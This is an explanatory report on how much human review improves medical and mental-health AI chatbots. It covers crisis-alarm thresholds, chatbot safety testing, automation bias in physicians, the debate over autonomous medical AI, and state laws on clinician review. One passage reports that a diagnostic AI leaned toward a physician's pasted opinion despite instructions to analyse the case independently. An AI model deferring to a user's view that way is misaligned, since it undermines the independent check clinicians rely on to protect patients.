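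The reviewers decide whether to notify someone, not whether ChatGPT's advice was right. They wouldn't see a wrong answer about stopping an antidepressant unless the user also wrote something that triggered an alert.

Few people may have a contact in place when they need one. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that its reporter and several other users had never heard from ChatGPT about the feature for nominating a contact. A colleague who opened a new account wasn't told about it either, and when she asked, the chatbot at first suggested she was thinking of another app. As of September 2026, the feature didn't work in voice conversations. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic in Alabama, told NPR that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden, which could make them reluctant to nominate anyone.

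### Missed crises and false alarms

The simplest way to trigger an alarm is with a list of words, but this misses people who express the same thing differently. In *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now* (2025), Hepburn sent several chatbots a message that mentioned "thoughts of not wanting to be here". Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, didn't show its usual help button, apparently because the message contained none of its trigger words. Newer systems use a model to classify messages by meaning, ideally taking the earlier conversation into account. In May 2026, OpenAI announced changes to help ChatGPT detect risk that emerges gradually, in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*.

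The developer then has to choose a threshold, meaning how strong the signs must be before the alarm goes off. A low threshold misses fewer crises but produces more false alarms. Therabot's model sometimes raised an alarm when people talked about death without intending to act on their thoughts. Grow Therapy's reviewers found that the software was unnecessarily sending people with panic symptoms to crisis resources, and the company adjusted the threshold. In the pilot described in *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8 percent of participants set off an alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours and found that nobody needed to be contacted.

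Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when crises are rare. Imagine a service with 100,000 conversations a month, in 100 of which the user is in a suicidal crisis. Its detector catches 95 percent of the crises and wrongly flags only 2 percent of the other conversations. It therefore raises 0.95 × 100 = 95 correct alarms and 0.02 × 99,900 = 1,998 false ones. The share of alarms that are genuine is

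95 / (95 + 1,998) = 4.5 percent,

or about one in 22. The table shows what happens if the service sets a stricter threshold, or if it uses the original detector with a group of users among whom crises are much more common.

| Invented service with 100,000 conversations | Crises caught | Crises missed | False alarms | Genuine share of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 crises, original threshold | 95 | 5 | 1,998 | 4.5% |
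| 100 crises, stricter threshold (catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.2%) | 80 | 20 | 200 | 29% |
| 5,000 crises, original threshold | 4,750 | 250 | 1,900 | 71% |

The stricter threshold removes nine tenths of the false alarms but misses 15 more people in crisis. A detector that would overwhelm the staff of a general chatbot could therefore work well in a clinic for people at high risk.

Human reviewers can filter out false alarms before anyone phones a relative. If each alarm took ten minutes to assess, the original detector would need about 350 hours of review a month, with reviewers available every night. A service can reduce this work by setting a low threshold for showing a helpline number, which does little harm to someone who doesn't need it, and requiring stronger evidence before locking a user out or telling their family.

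Services differ on whether the chatbot should keep talking to a user who may be in danger. Grow Therapy pauses the conversation when the concern is serious. Therabot shows a flashing button that connects the user to emergency services or a crisis line, and a member of staff calls or texts. The chatbot keeps talking even if the user won't answer the phone. Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the project, told Hepburn that he would rather people keep something they are already willing to use. His argument is strongest when staff are also trying to reach the person. Without them, the chatbot may be the only source of help for someone in danger, and it may say the wrong thing. But a pause can push a user towards a different chatbot. Scult and colleagues say that clients generally recognise the advantages of a supervised one, though the company wouldn't see what a client typed elsewhere.

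### When no human is available

If the woman in the medicine case wrote at one in the morning that her family would be better off without her, Grow Therapy's alert would go to a therapist who is probably asleep. A trusted contact might be asleep too, and ChatGPT has no one to notify if the user hasn't chosen one. OpenAI warns that Trusted Contact isn't an emergency service and that users shouldn't rely on it alone for safety. The person most likely to be awake is a crisis line counsellor, who hasn't read the conversation and can help only if the user makes contact. The chatbot's own reply therefore matters most when people are hardest to reach. The chatbot needs to ask directly about suicide, make it easy to reach the crisis line and encourage the user to be with someone.

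### Testing the chatbot instead of checking each reply

VERA-MH is an open-source test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, made by Spring Health, a US mental health company. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Clinicians wrote ten fictional users who differ in how close they are to suicide and how openly they talk about it. A language model plays each user in a conversation with the chatbot. Another model reads the whole conversation and rates the chatbot on whether it noticed the risk, asked about it directly, guided the user to human help, stayed supportive and respected the limits of what an AI should do.

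The judge is useful only if its ratings match those of clinicians. In an early check, they matched between 41 and 60 percent of the time, depending on what it was rating, and the judge tended to be too lenient. Bentley, Belli and colleagues, in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, tested a revised version in 2026 with 90 simulated conversations. Three clinicians from a group of six rated each conversation independently. The researchers measured agreement with a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

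α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

An agreement score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The clinicians scored 0.77 with one another, and the judge scored 0.81 with their majority view. A majority view smooths out individual clinicians' odd ratings, so the higher score doesn't mean that the judge was better than a clinician. When the researchers treated the judge as one more rater, agreement was 0.76, almost the same as among the clinicians alone.

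Clinicians are also an imperfect standard. When two of them disagreed, the most common split was between rating the chatbot's behaviour best practice and rating it potentially very harmful. A majority of clinicians placed 106 ratings in the most harmful category, and the four models that the researchers tried as judges missed between 16 and 24 of them. A developer who relied on the judge alone could release a chatbot with faults that clinicians would have caught.

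When clinicians rated whether the chatbot had asked about risk, they found a serious failure in more than half of their ratings, almost always because it hadn't clearly asked whether the user was suicidal or safe. The chatbots tested ran on GPT-4o, GPT-5 and a preview of Gemini 3. Newer models have replaced these, but a developer can repeat an automated test on every new version.

Simulated users may be easier to help than real ones. Clinicians rated the simulated users' communication as only somewhat realistic, with a median score of 3 out of 5. The users' openness about suicidal thoughts matched the designers' intent in only 36.5 percent of ratings. Spring Health employed all of the clinicians, so a check by outsiders would be valuable.

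Weilnhammer and colleagues found much weaker agreement when 27 clinicians rated single exchanges for concerning behaviour. Ratings correlated at 0.41 between two clinicians and at 0.49 between a clinician and an automated judge. These correlations aren't directly comparable with alpha, but clinicians probably agree more when they have training, detailed criteria and the whole conversation to read.

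### What users should know about who is reading

A company could describe very different arrangements as "human oversight".

| Arrangement | What a person reads | When | What that person can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAILEY | The post and the suggested wording | Before replying | Write whatever they choose |
| Therabot trial | Every chatbot reply | After the user receives it | Correct the advice, call or text the user |
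| Grow Therapy's coach | Alerts, a selection of conversations, and any others the therapist opens | After an alert, or later | Contact the client, restore or remove access, improve the system |
| ChatGPT's Trusted Contact | Cases that set off the alarm | Within an hour, if OpenAI meets its aim | Approve a message to the contact |

Users who are told only that clinicians oversee a chatbot may think someone is following the conversation live, much as Gallup's respondents may have imagined a doctor reading every case. That belief could be dangerous, because someone who writes about suicide and hears from nobody might conclude that a professional has read the message and isn't worried, when no human has seen it.

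Other users may not expect anyone to read what they write, and some would confide less if they knew someone could. Grow Therapy, for example, lets the client's therapist and designated quality staff read conversations. People might tell more to a service that hid such access, but it would be using confidences they hadn't knowingly shared with a human. OpenAI's arrangement gives users more control over what relatives learn, since users choose the contact, can remove that person at any time and know that the contact won't see the conversation.

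The best time to ask for consent is before a crisis. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention charity, told NPR about focus groups with people who had experienced suicidal thoughts or survived an attempt. Participants wanted to choose a trusted contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, would ideally offer all users that choice before any emergency.

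Users also need to know what the human will do and how soon. For a coach like Grow Therapy's, an honest notice might say that the client's therapist can read the conversations but usually won't read all of them, and that an alert sent at night may go unseen until morning.

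## How well human checking catches errors

A human check makes an AI's answers more accurate only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce. Reviewers do introduce some, for example by overruling a correct diagnosis or adding an antibiotic that the patient doesn't need. A better AI leaves fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil, so a reviewer who improves a weak system's answers could make a strong system's answers less accurate.

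### When a check lowers the error rate

Suppose an AI gets a share *e* of its answers wrong. A reviewer corrects a share *d* of those errors but spoils a share *f* of the correct answers. After review,

final error rate = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f.

The errors left after review are those the reviewer misses plus those the reviewer adds. Review lowers the total only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they add. This happens when ed is greater than (1 − e)f, where e is the share of chatbot answers that are wrong, d is the share of wrong answers the reviewer corrects, and f is the share of correct answers the reviewer makes wrong. The table shows a hypothetical reviewer who corrects 60 percent of errors and makes 1 percent of correct answers wrong.

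| AI's error rate | Errors corrected per 10,000 answers | Correct answers spoiled per 10,000 answers | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 300 | 95 | 2.95% |
| 2% | 120 | 98 | 1.78% |
| 1% | 60 | 99 | 1.39% |

This reviewer breaks even when the AI's error rate is *f*/(*d* + *f*), or about 1.6 percent. For a reviewer who approves everything unread, *d* and *f* are both zero. They neither fix nor add errors, but patients still have to wait for the check.

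Errors also differ in severity, so counting them isn't enough to tell whether a check is worthwhile. In the last row of the table, the reviewer corrects 60 errors and adds 99. The check is still worth having if the 60 include several cases where a patient was told to stop an antidepressant abruptly, and most of the 99 are unnecessary blood tests. But if the reviewer mostly fixes trivial slips and misses dangerous drug interactions, the check is worth less than it appears from the table.

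The same reviewer can also have a much higher *d* for the antidepressant question, where the error is obvious to a clinician, than for the photographed rash, where it isn't.

### How often physicians correct the AI

Automation bias can take two forms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users of automated systems in fields such as aviation have both followed wrong advice and missed problems that the system failed to flag. A clinician checking a chatbot's answer could likewise approve a wrong diagnosis or fail to notice that the answer left out a possible cause, such as thyroid disease.

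Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) give enough detail in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* to estimate both *d* and *f*. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 exam-style questions, then saw an AI's answer with its cited sources and could change their own. Seeing the AI's answers raised their accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 percent.

The physicians were much worse at checking the AI's answers. The study's counts imply that the AI was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions and that the physicians ended up with the right answer in only 31 of those, so *d* is about 34 percent. The AI was right in the other 644, but the physicians ended up with a wrong answer in 67 of them, so *f* is about 10 percent. The physicians' final error rate was 17.4 percent, compared with 12.5 percent for the AI alone.

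A clinician reviewing a draft would probably replace fewer correct answers with wrong ones. In 61 of those 67 cases, the physicians had started with a wrong answer and didn't adopt the AI's correct one, whereas a reviewer who reads the draft first has no earlier answer to defend. The questions also came from public test sets that may have been in the AI's training data, so the results could overstate how well it would do with new patients.

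Other researchers plant errors so that they know what physicians should catch. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in how to use AI and evaluate its output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of them received recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases, and their diagnostic scores were 14 percentage points lower than the other group's.

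According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*, only about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read a faulty recommendation was probably larger than 14 points. But the comparison group had ChatGPT's unaltered advice, and part of the gap may reflect how much that advice helped them. The trial therefore can't show whether faulty advice was worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy well below its level without AI.

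Older research with images found even stronger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced readers. The first ten suggestions were all right, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Users would probably stop trusting a deployed system with that error rate, so the figures show how far physicians can be misled rather than how often it happens.

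A reviewer who agrees with a wrong AI may have made the same mistake independently. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 Spanish family doctors conduct 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8 percent of the time, compared with 38.8 percent for doctors who couldn't see it. The difference could be due to chance, but the doctors who couldn't see the suggestion weren't deferring to it. Some cases mislead both people and machines, and a human check is weakest on those cases, however carefully the reviewer reads.

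Clinicians catch a much larger share of errors when they check a record of something they witnessed. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted medical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. If reviewers added few errors of their own, *d* is near 88 percent. In 50 drafts, *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* found one invented item, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the one who didn't was the least experienced.

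*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs that physicians in real care were copying the chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely tell the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who didn't. That makes wholesale copying unlikely, but it doesn't show that the physicians would have caught a serious error.

### What makes an error easier or harder to notice

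Time pressure may affect the size of reviewers' mistakes more than their number. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without AI advice. In the 560 assessments made with AI advice, the experts abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice 38 times (about 7 percent) and fixed a wrong one after correct advice 29 times. These numbers are too small to show a reliable difference between the two. Wrong advice overturned correct judgements at about the same rate whether or not the experts were hurried, but their estimates were further from the truth when they were short of time.

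Workload is a problem partly because a good AI gives reviewers little practice at finding errors. Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026) reports that Michelle Mello asked whether it is fair to make a physician the human in the loop when the AI has been right the last 20 times. If 1 percent of an AI's answers are wrong, 20 randomly chosen answers have an 82 percent chance of all being right (0.99²⁰). Most reviewers will therefore have learned to trust the system before they see its first mistake.

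How much reviewers change also varies widely from person to person. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, individual physicians changed, on average, from 1.9 to 69.3 percent of the words in AI-drafted notes. Physicians left 14.9 percent of the notes untouched, though some of those may have needed no changes.

Cited sources can make an AI's errors harder to catch. Chanda and colleagues looked at cases where the physician had started with the right answer and the AI was wrong. When none of the AI's sources seemed to support its answer, physicians kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. The groups are small, and the physicians may have been less sure of themselves on the questions where a source looked convincing. Even so, a citation can evidently make an error look already checked. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence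 of humanness* also reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify.

A warning about the particular case seems more useful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested one with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, a much newer model than most of these trials used. Three of the six recommendations again contained planted errors. Half of the physicians were told how accurate ChatGPT is on standard tests and saw a traffic light beside each recommendation, based on the average rating from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. That estimate is imprecise (1.4 to 13.9 points), and the method depends on the other models detecting the error. If all three miss it, a green light could reassure a physician who would otherwise have had doubts.

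Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested whether 70 US physicians using a customised GPT-4 did better when they formed their own opinion before seeing the AI's. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 percent, and those who saw it second scored 82 percent, which isn't a significant difference. Those who saw it first did better on the final diagnosis and next steps. But the AI was usually right in this trial, so seeing its answer early mostly helped. The order could matter more when the AI is wrong, which this trial wasn't designed to test.

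Everett and colleagues also saw signs that the physicians influenced the AI. When physicians pasted in their own assessment along with the case, the AI seemed to lean towards it, despite instructions to analyse the case independently first. A clinician who wants an independent second opinion should probably not tell the AI what they think.

Contact with the patient helps a reviewer most in catching omissions. *For the record* notes that omissions are particularly hard to spot because the reviewer has to recognise what is missing, but a doctor who was in the room may remember what the draft leaves out.

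Finally, reviewers may lose their diagnostic skill. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) mentions evidence of declining skill among endoscopists who had worked with AI-assisted colonoscopy. A doctor who spends years approving diagnoses and rarely makes one could become worse at recognising a wrong one. In the formula, *d* would fall while better AI lowers *e*. The trials described here can't detect such a decline because each physician took part only briefly.

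### AI alone, clinicians alone and both together

Most studies find that clinicians are more accurate with AI than without it, but many also find that clinicians using AI are no more accurate than the AI alone. The table shows three experiments that allow both comparisons. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes the first, a 2024 trial with 50 physicians.

| Experiment | Clinicians alone | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
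|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 trial, written cases | 74% | 76% | About 90% |
| Everett and colleagues, written cases | 75% | 82–85% | 87–90% |
| Chanda and colleagues, dermatology questions | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

In Everett's trial, physicians worked through the case with an AI designed for collaboration, and the AI's lead over them wasn't significant. In the 2024 trial, physicians had access to a chatbot and gained almost nothing from it. Better design and training could therefore close much of the gap between assisted physicians and AI alone. All three experiments used models that are now out of date. Newer models would probably do better alone, but it is less clear how much better physicians would do with them.

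In a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, not all of them medical, people with AI outperformed people alone in 85 percent of the studies, according to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*. On average, though, the combination did slightly worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Medical Economics adds that the combination beat both when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

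Comparing doctors who use a chatbot with doctors working alone is right for a hospital that wants to improve its doctors' diagnoses. The man with the rash already has a chatbot's answer, so he needs to know whether a clinician would improve on it. The same experiment can encourage the hospital and discourage him if it finds that doctors do better with a chatbot than without one, but no better than the chatbot alone.

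Physicians sometimes improve on AI. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* compared explanations of end-of-life care in an intensive care unit. Healthcare professionals gave a score of 4 or more for medical validity to an estimated 85.4 percent of the AI drafts that physicians had revised, compared with 64.6 percent of physicians' own explanations and 53.3 percent of the AI's. A written explanation can combine the strengths of both authors, whereas someone who disagrees with an AI about a diagnosis has to choose between two answers. But physicians' input also improved AI diagnoses in a case-solving study reported in *Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions*.

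How people and AI divide the work may also matter. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies in which clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the work over to the other, which is closer to what happens when a person approves a finished draft.

### What a check costs in clinician time

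Reviewing an AI's work can take nearly as long as doing it. In one simulation cited in *For the record*, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. Cusacovich and colleagues found that consultations took 10.7 percent longer with their AI assistant. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies and found an average time difference of 0.4 minutes, but the true effect could be a saving or a loss of more than four minutes.

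AI drafts don't reliably save time on replies to patients' messages either, even though these are shorter. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real pilots seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit them, although many felt less burdened. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care physicians, which concluded that editing a draft may take longer than writing the reply from scratch.

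The time needed to prevent one error rises steeply as the AI improves. If each check takes 4.5 minutes, 10,000 checks take 750 hours, in which clinicians could see 3,000 patients for 15 minutes each. With the invented reviewer from the first table and an AI error rate of 5 percent, review prevents 205 more errors than it adds, or one for about every 3.7 hours of checking. At 2 percent, it prevents 22 more than it adds, or one for about every 34 hours. At 1 percent, the same 750 hours of checking would leave patients with 39 more errors than no review.

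### The case for removing routine review

In August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in the medical journal *JAMA* that human review will soon do more harm than good in parts of medicine. In their essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, they argue that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at taking a patient's history, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. They expect AI to be ready to work alone in some workflows, and maybe many, by 2030.

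They say a physician would make such a system worse through loss of skill and algorithm aversion, the tendency to override an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate. According to Medical Economics, this aversion is strongest among highly trained experts. Algorithm aversion raises *f*, while automation bias lowers *d*, and the same people can show both. Physicians in Chanda's study rejected the AI's correct answer in 61 cases where they were wrong, and gave up their own correct answer in 17 cases where the AI was wrong.

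Much of the supporting evidence comes from simulated cases, as Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge, but they also cite a 2023 trial in which patients with type 2 diabetes used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin. Half reached their best dose within 15 days, while patients with standard care typically took more than 56. Insulin adjustment follows clear rules and gives quick feedback, so it is easier to hand over to AI than working out why someone is tired. Two of Emanuel's co-authors also have financial interests in the outcome. Neal Khosla runs the medical AI company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI.

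### Replies to the case

Robert Wachter, a physician whose book on medical AI prompted Emanuel to study the subject, agrees that AI will often outperform doctors when someone has already assembled the facts, and that doctors may sometimes get in the way. For cases where nobody has assembled the facts, Wachter pointed to the British experiment by Bean and colleagues, in which chatbots did much worse with members of the public than with complete written cases. In a reply published in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026), Emanuel and Abe Baker-Butler object that those participants were describing somebody else's symptoms, and that a patient with the worst headache of her life would say so. Some patients surely would, but the objection doesn't cover those who leave out symptoms because they don't know the symptoms matter.

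Their better evidence is a study of 461 real visits to a virtual urgent care service. An AI questioned each patient by chat and recommended treatment. The physicians had access to the AI's recommendations, though they may not all have read them, and their own recommendations were rated lower than the AI's. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* adds that the study covered mostly simple respiratory and urinary complaints, and that the AI declined to give a recommendation in about a fifth of cases. It is good for a medical AI to decline when unsure, but the service still needs physicians for those cases.

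Rare, severe errors are harder to rule out. An error that occurs once in 10,000 visits has about a 95 percent chance of not appearing in a study of 461. Solomon (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in genomic medicine*, cites a patient who spent a long time in hospital after following AI advice to replace table salt with sodium bromide, and another whose stroke care was delayed by a chatbot's false reassurance. Neither patient had consulted a clinician about the advice, and almost any clinician would have objected to the bromide. Checking could therefore be worthwhile if it caught a few such answers, even if it slightly increased the number of minor mistakes. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that doctors make grave errors too, including about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year. That is a fair point about doctors working alone, but a reviewer causes a serious error only by changing a safe answer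 into a dangerous one, which is probably less common.

Accountability is a reason to keep a clinician even if the AI is more accurate. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarises the argument of physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman that choosing a treatment means deciding which risks a particular patient should accept. Sometimes the right choice departs from the guidelines, and someone has to answer for it. They think a clinician owns a decision only if they still reason about it. Their argument gives little support to having a doctor approve 200 drafts in an afternoon, but it does support having one who discusses the antidepressant with the woman and expects to see her again.

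Patients may also simply want a human. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, asked in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in the emergency room. Wachter expects patients to keep valuing what physicians offer besides diagnosis and treatment. Solomon, a geneticist, thinks such preferences may not matter much, because AI is cheap and always available and health systems will have strong financial reasons to use it. He could be right about what will happen, but AI's low price doesn't show that patients are wrong to want a doctor. A patient can reasonably accept a slightly higher chance of error to have a doctor who knows them. But patients can make that choice only if they know the error rates with and without the doctor, and most people assume that the doctor makes the answer safer.

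### Checking fewer answers

A health service can have people review only the riskier answers. In the earlier example, an AI gets 1 percent of 10,000 answers wrong. If the service could identify 1,000 riskier answers that contain half of those errors, the error rate among them would be 5 percent. The same reviewer would correct 30 and spoil nine or ten, reducing the total from 100 errors to about 80 in 75 hours of work. Reviewing all 10,000 would take 750 hours and raise the total to 139. Identifying the risky answers is difficult, though, because an AI can give a confident but wrong answer about a rash that looks harmless.

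Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose deciding separately for each task how much an AI may do without a clinician's approval. Their scale has five levels, from AI that only supplies information to AI that manages care and adapts its own scope. The crucial step is from the third level, where a clinician authorises each action, to the fourth, where the AI acts within set limits without approval for each case. They would allow that step only with evidence from the place where the system is used, and would move a task back down if the conditions behind that evidence no longer held. A clinic could then let an AI renew a long-standing prescription by itself but still require a clinician to approve any change to an antidepressant.

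## What the law requires and who is liable

Several US states now require a clinician to check some of what AI produces in mental health care. The clinician's task ranges from approving a treatment plan to correcting session notes. In Utah, a therapy chatbot can operate without anyone reading its answers.

### From approving a plan to correcting notes

Illinois has one of the strictest laws. Under *Public Act 104-0054*, only a licensed professional may offer therapy to the public. That professional may not let AI make therapeutic decisions on its own, detect clients' emotions or hold therapeutic conversations with them. AI may draft a treatment plan if the professional reviews and approves it. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation.

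A human check therefore makes an AI-written plan legal, but it doesn't make a therapy chatbot legal. The Act counts emotional support and therapeutic strategies as therapeutic communication, so a therapist who gave clients something like Grow Therapy's coach would probably break the law even if she read every conversation. The Act also doesn't define "review", so a therapist who glanced at a plan for ten seconds before approving it could claim to have complied.

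The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) restricts AI even more. Therapists and psychiatrists may use it for administrative work but not in direct patient care, and they must check the accuracy of any records and notes it produces. Clinicians can do this fairly well because they were in the session. Companies may not offer AI "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it, and they risk penalties of up to $15,000 per violation. The ban probably does not cover ChatGPT because it is a general chatbot, even though many people use it for support.

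Utah regulates therapy chatbots instead of banning them. Under Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025), a chatbot must disclose that it is AI before first use, after a week's absence and whenever a user asks. Companies may not sell users' health information. No clinician has to read the answers, but the law encourages companies to check the chatbot as a whole. Utah Code's *Mental health chatbots* gives a company a defence against charges of unlawful or unprofessional practice if it filed a safety policy with the state and followed it. The policy must describe how licensed therapists take part in development and review, and how the company tests that the chatbot poses no greater risk than a licensed therapist would.

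Most of the 2026 laws on AI in therapy are closer to the Illinois model. Laws in Colorado and Maine also bar AI from therapeutic conversations with clients and require a professional to review its treatment plans (Manatt Health, *Health AI Policy Tracker*, 2026). Rhode Island's restrictions take effect in January 2027 (Becker's Behavioral Health, *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026*, 2026). The Vermont Legislature's *H.816* (2026) makes the professional legally accountable for any use of AI in mental health services. A Texas rule requires behaviour analysts to personally verify AI-assisted treatment material and record the check in the client's file. Tennessee's law is much weaker and only forbids companies to present AI as a qualified mental health professional (Healthcare Law Insights, 2026).

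| Law | What a professional must do | What the duty covers | In force since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah, 2025 | Nothing for individual answers | – | 7 May 2025 |
| Nevada, 2025 | "independently review the accuracy" | Records and session notes | 1 July 2025 |
| Illinois, 2025 | "review and approval" | Recommendations and treatment plans | 1 August 2025 |
| Vermont, 2026 | "review, approve, and remain legally accountable" | Any use of AI in mental health services | 17 June 2026 |

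Outside mental health, Alabama, Colorado, Georgia and Minnesota have prohibited insurers from refusing coverage based on AI alone, according to Manatt Health. Pew's respondents opposed using AI to decide claims more than any other use of it.

### Europe and the federal regulator

The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to intervene in high-risk AI systems, but not that they approve each answer. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the person overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on them, override an output and stop the system. A hospital using such a system must assign oversight to someone with the training and authority to do it. High-risk systems include AI in medical devices that need outside assessment, but probably not a general chatbot whose maker doesn't market it for medical use. The Act as adopted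 in 2024 applied these duties to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028.

In the United States, a clinician's ability to check software can determine whether the FDA regulates it as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises clinicians, if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. It doesn't exempt software that advises patients. But the FDA judges a product largely by the use its maker intends, so a company that doesn't offer its chatbot as a treatment may avoid device rules. When the agency's advisers met in November 2025 to discuss generative AI devices for mental health, it had not authorised any.

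### Utah's attempt to define a real review

On 24 November 2026, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published draft legislation for 2027 that is much more specific about review than the Illinois Act. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a "meaningful review" under the draft is one in which a licensed provider evaluates the specific output for that patient before it reaches them, and has the authority to change or reject it.

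Under the draft, a provider can't meet the review requirement by checking a sample, checking after the patient has the output, confirming that a form is complete, or letting the output go ahead unless a clinician stops it. A review also doesn't count if the clinician is overloaded, rushed or not told enough to assess the case.

AMIE's arrangement, in which a doctor reads the whole interview before releasing any advice, could meet this definition. The power to override that Gallup asked about would not be enough by itself. Excluding overloaded reviewers is probably the most valuable part of the definition, because it targets the inattentive approval that makes a human check worthless. It will also be the hardest part to enforce, because an inspector can tell from a log when a doctor approved an answer but not how much thought went into it. The inspector could at least compare the number of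 approvals with the hours worked.

Systems that act before a provider reviews them, or without meaningful review, could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state like the one behind Doctronic's renewal pilot. Such an agreement could not waive malpractice liability.

Tanatarova reports that Utah's draft would require providers to inform patients when they use certain AI systems. Most Americans want to be told, but a patient who knows AI was used still may not know whether anyone checked its answer. Hospitals would also have to record, for each AI tool, which patients it is used on, when a clinician must review it and who is legally responsible. Federal policy, by contrast, is reducing disclosure requirements. Nonalgorithmic reports that from 28 December 2026, a federal rule will no longer require certified health record systems to disclose how their predictive tools were built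 and how they perform. Utah's draft would make hospitals responsible for obtaining that information before they deploy a tool.

### When a clinician approves a wrong answer

To win a malpractice case, a patient generally has to show that the clinician fell below the standard of care, which is what a reasonably careful clinician would have done, and that this caused the harm. Approving an AI's mistake isn't automatically negligent. Under Utah's draft, courts would presume that a clinician who acted on a wrong output had met the standard if nothing the system showed could reasonably have revealed the error. The patient could overturn that presumption by showing that a reasonable provider would have caught the error.

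If a clinician approved the advice to stop the antidepressant, the presumption would almost certainly fail, because nearly any clinician would recognise the mistake. The outcome is less clear for the rash. The clinician could argue that it looked exactly like dry skin in the photograph. The patient's lawyer could answer that a reasonable clinician would have asked whether anyone else at home was itching, or would have declined to judge from a photograph. A jury would have to decide, so a clinician can't know in advance how much checking is enough.

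The presumption would protect only the clinician. Hospitals and developers could still be liable, including for how they chose, set up or monitored the system. For systems that act before review, the draft treats whoever controls the system as a healthcare provider. That includes the developer and anyone who can in practice configure or disable the system, and the patient could recover the full amount from any one of them. This would help a patient whose claim is worth more than a start-up can pay. But Nonalgorithmic points out that a hospital that configures such a system might also count as a controller, which could make hospitals reluctant to use one.

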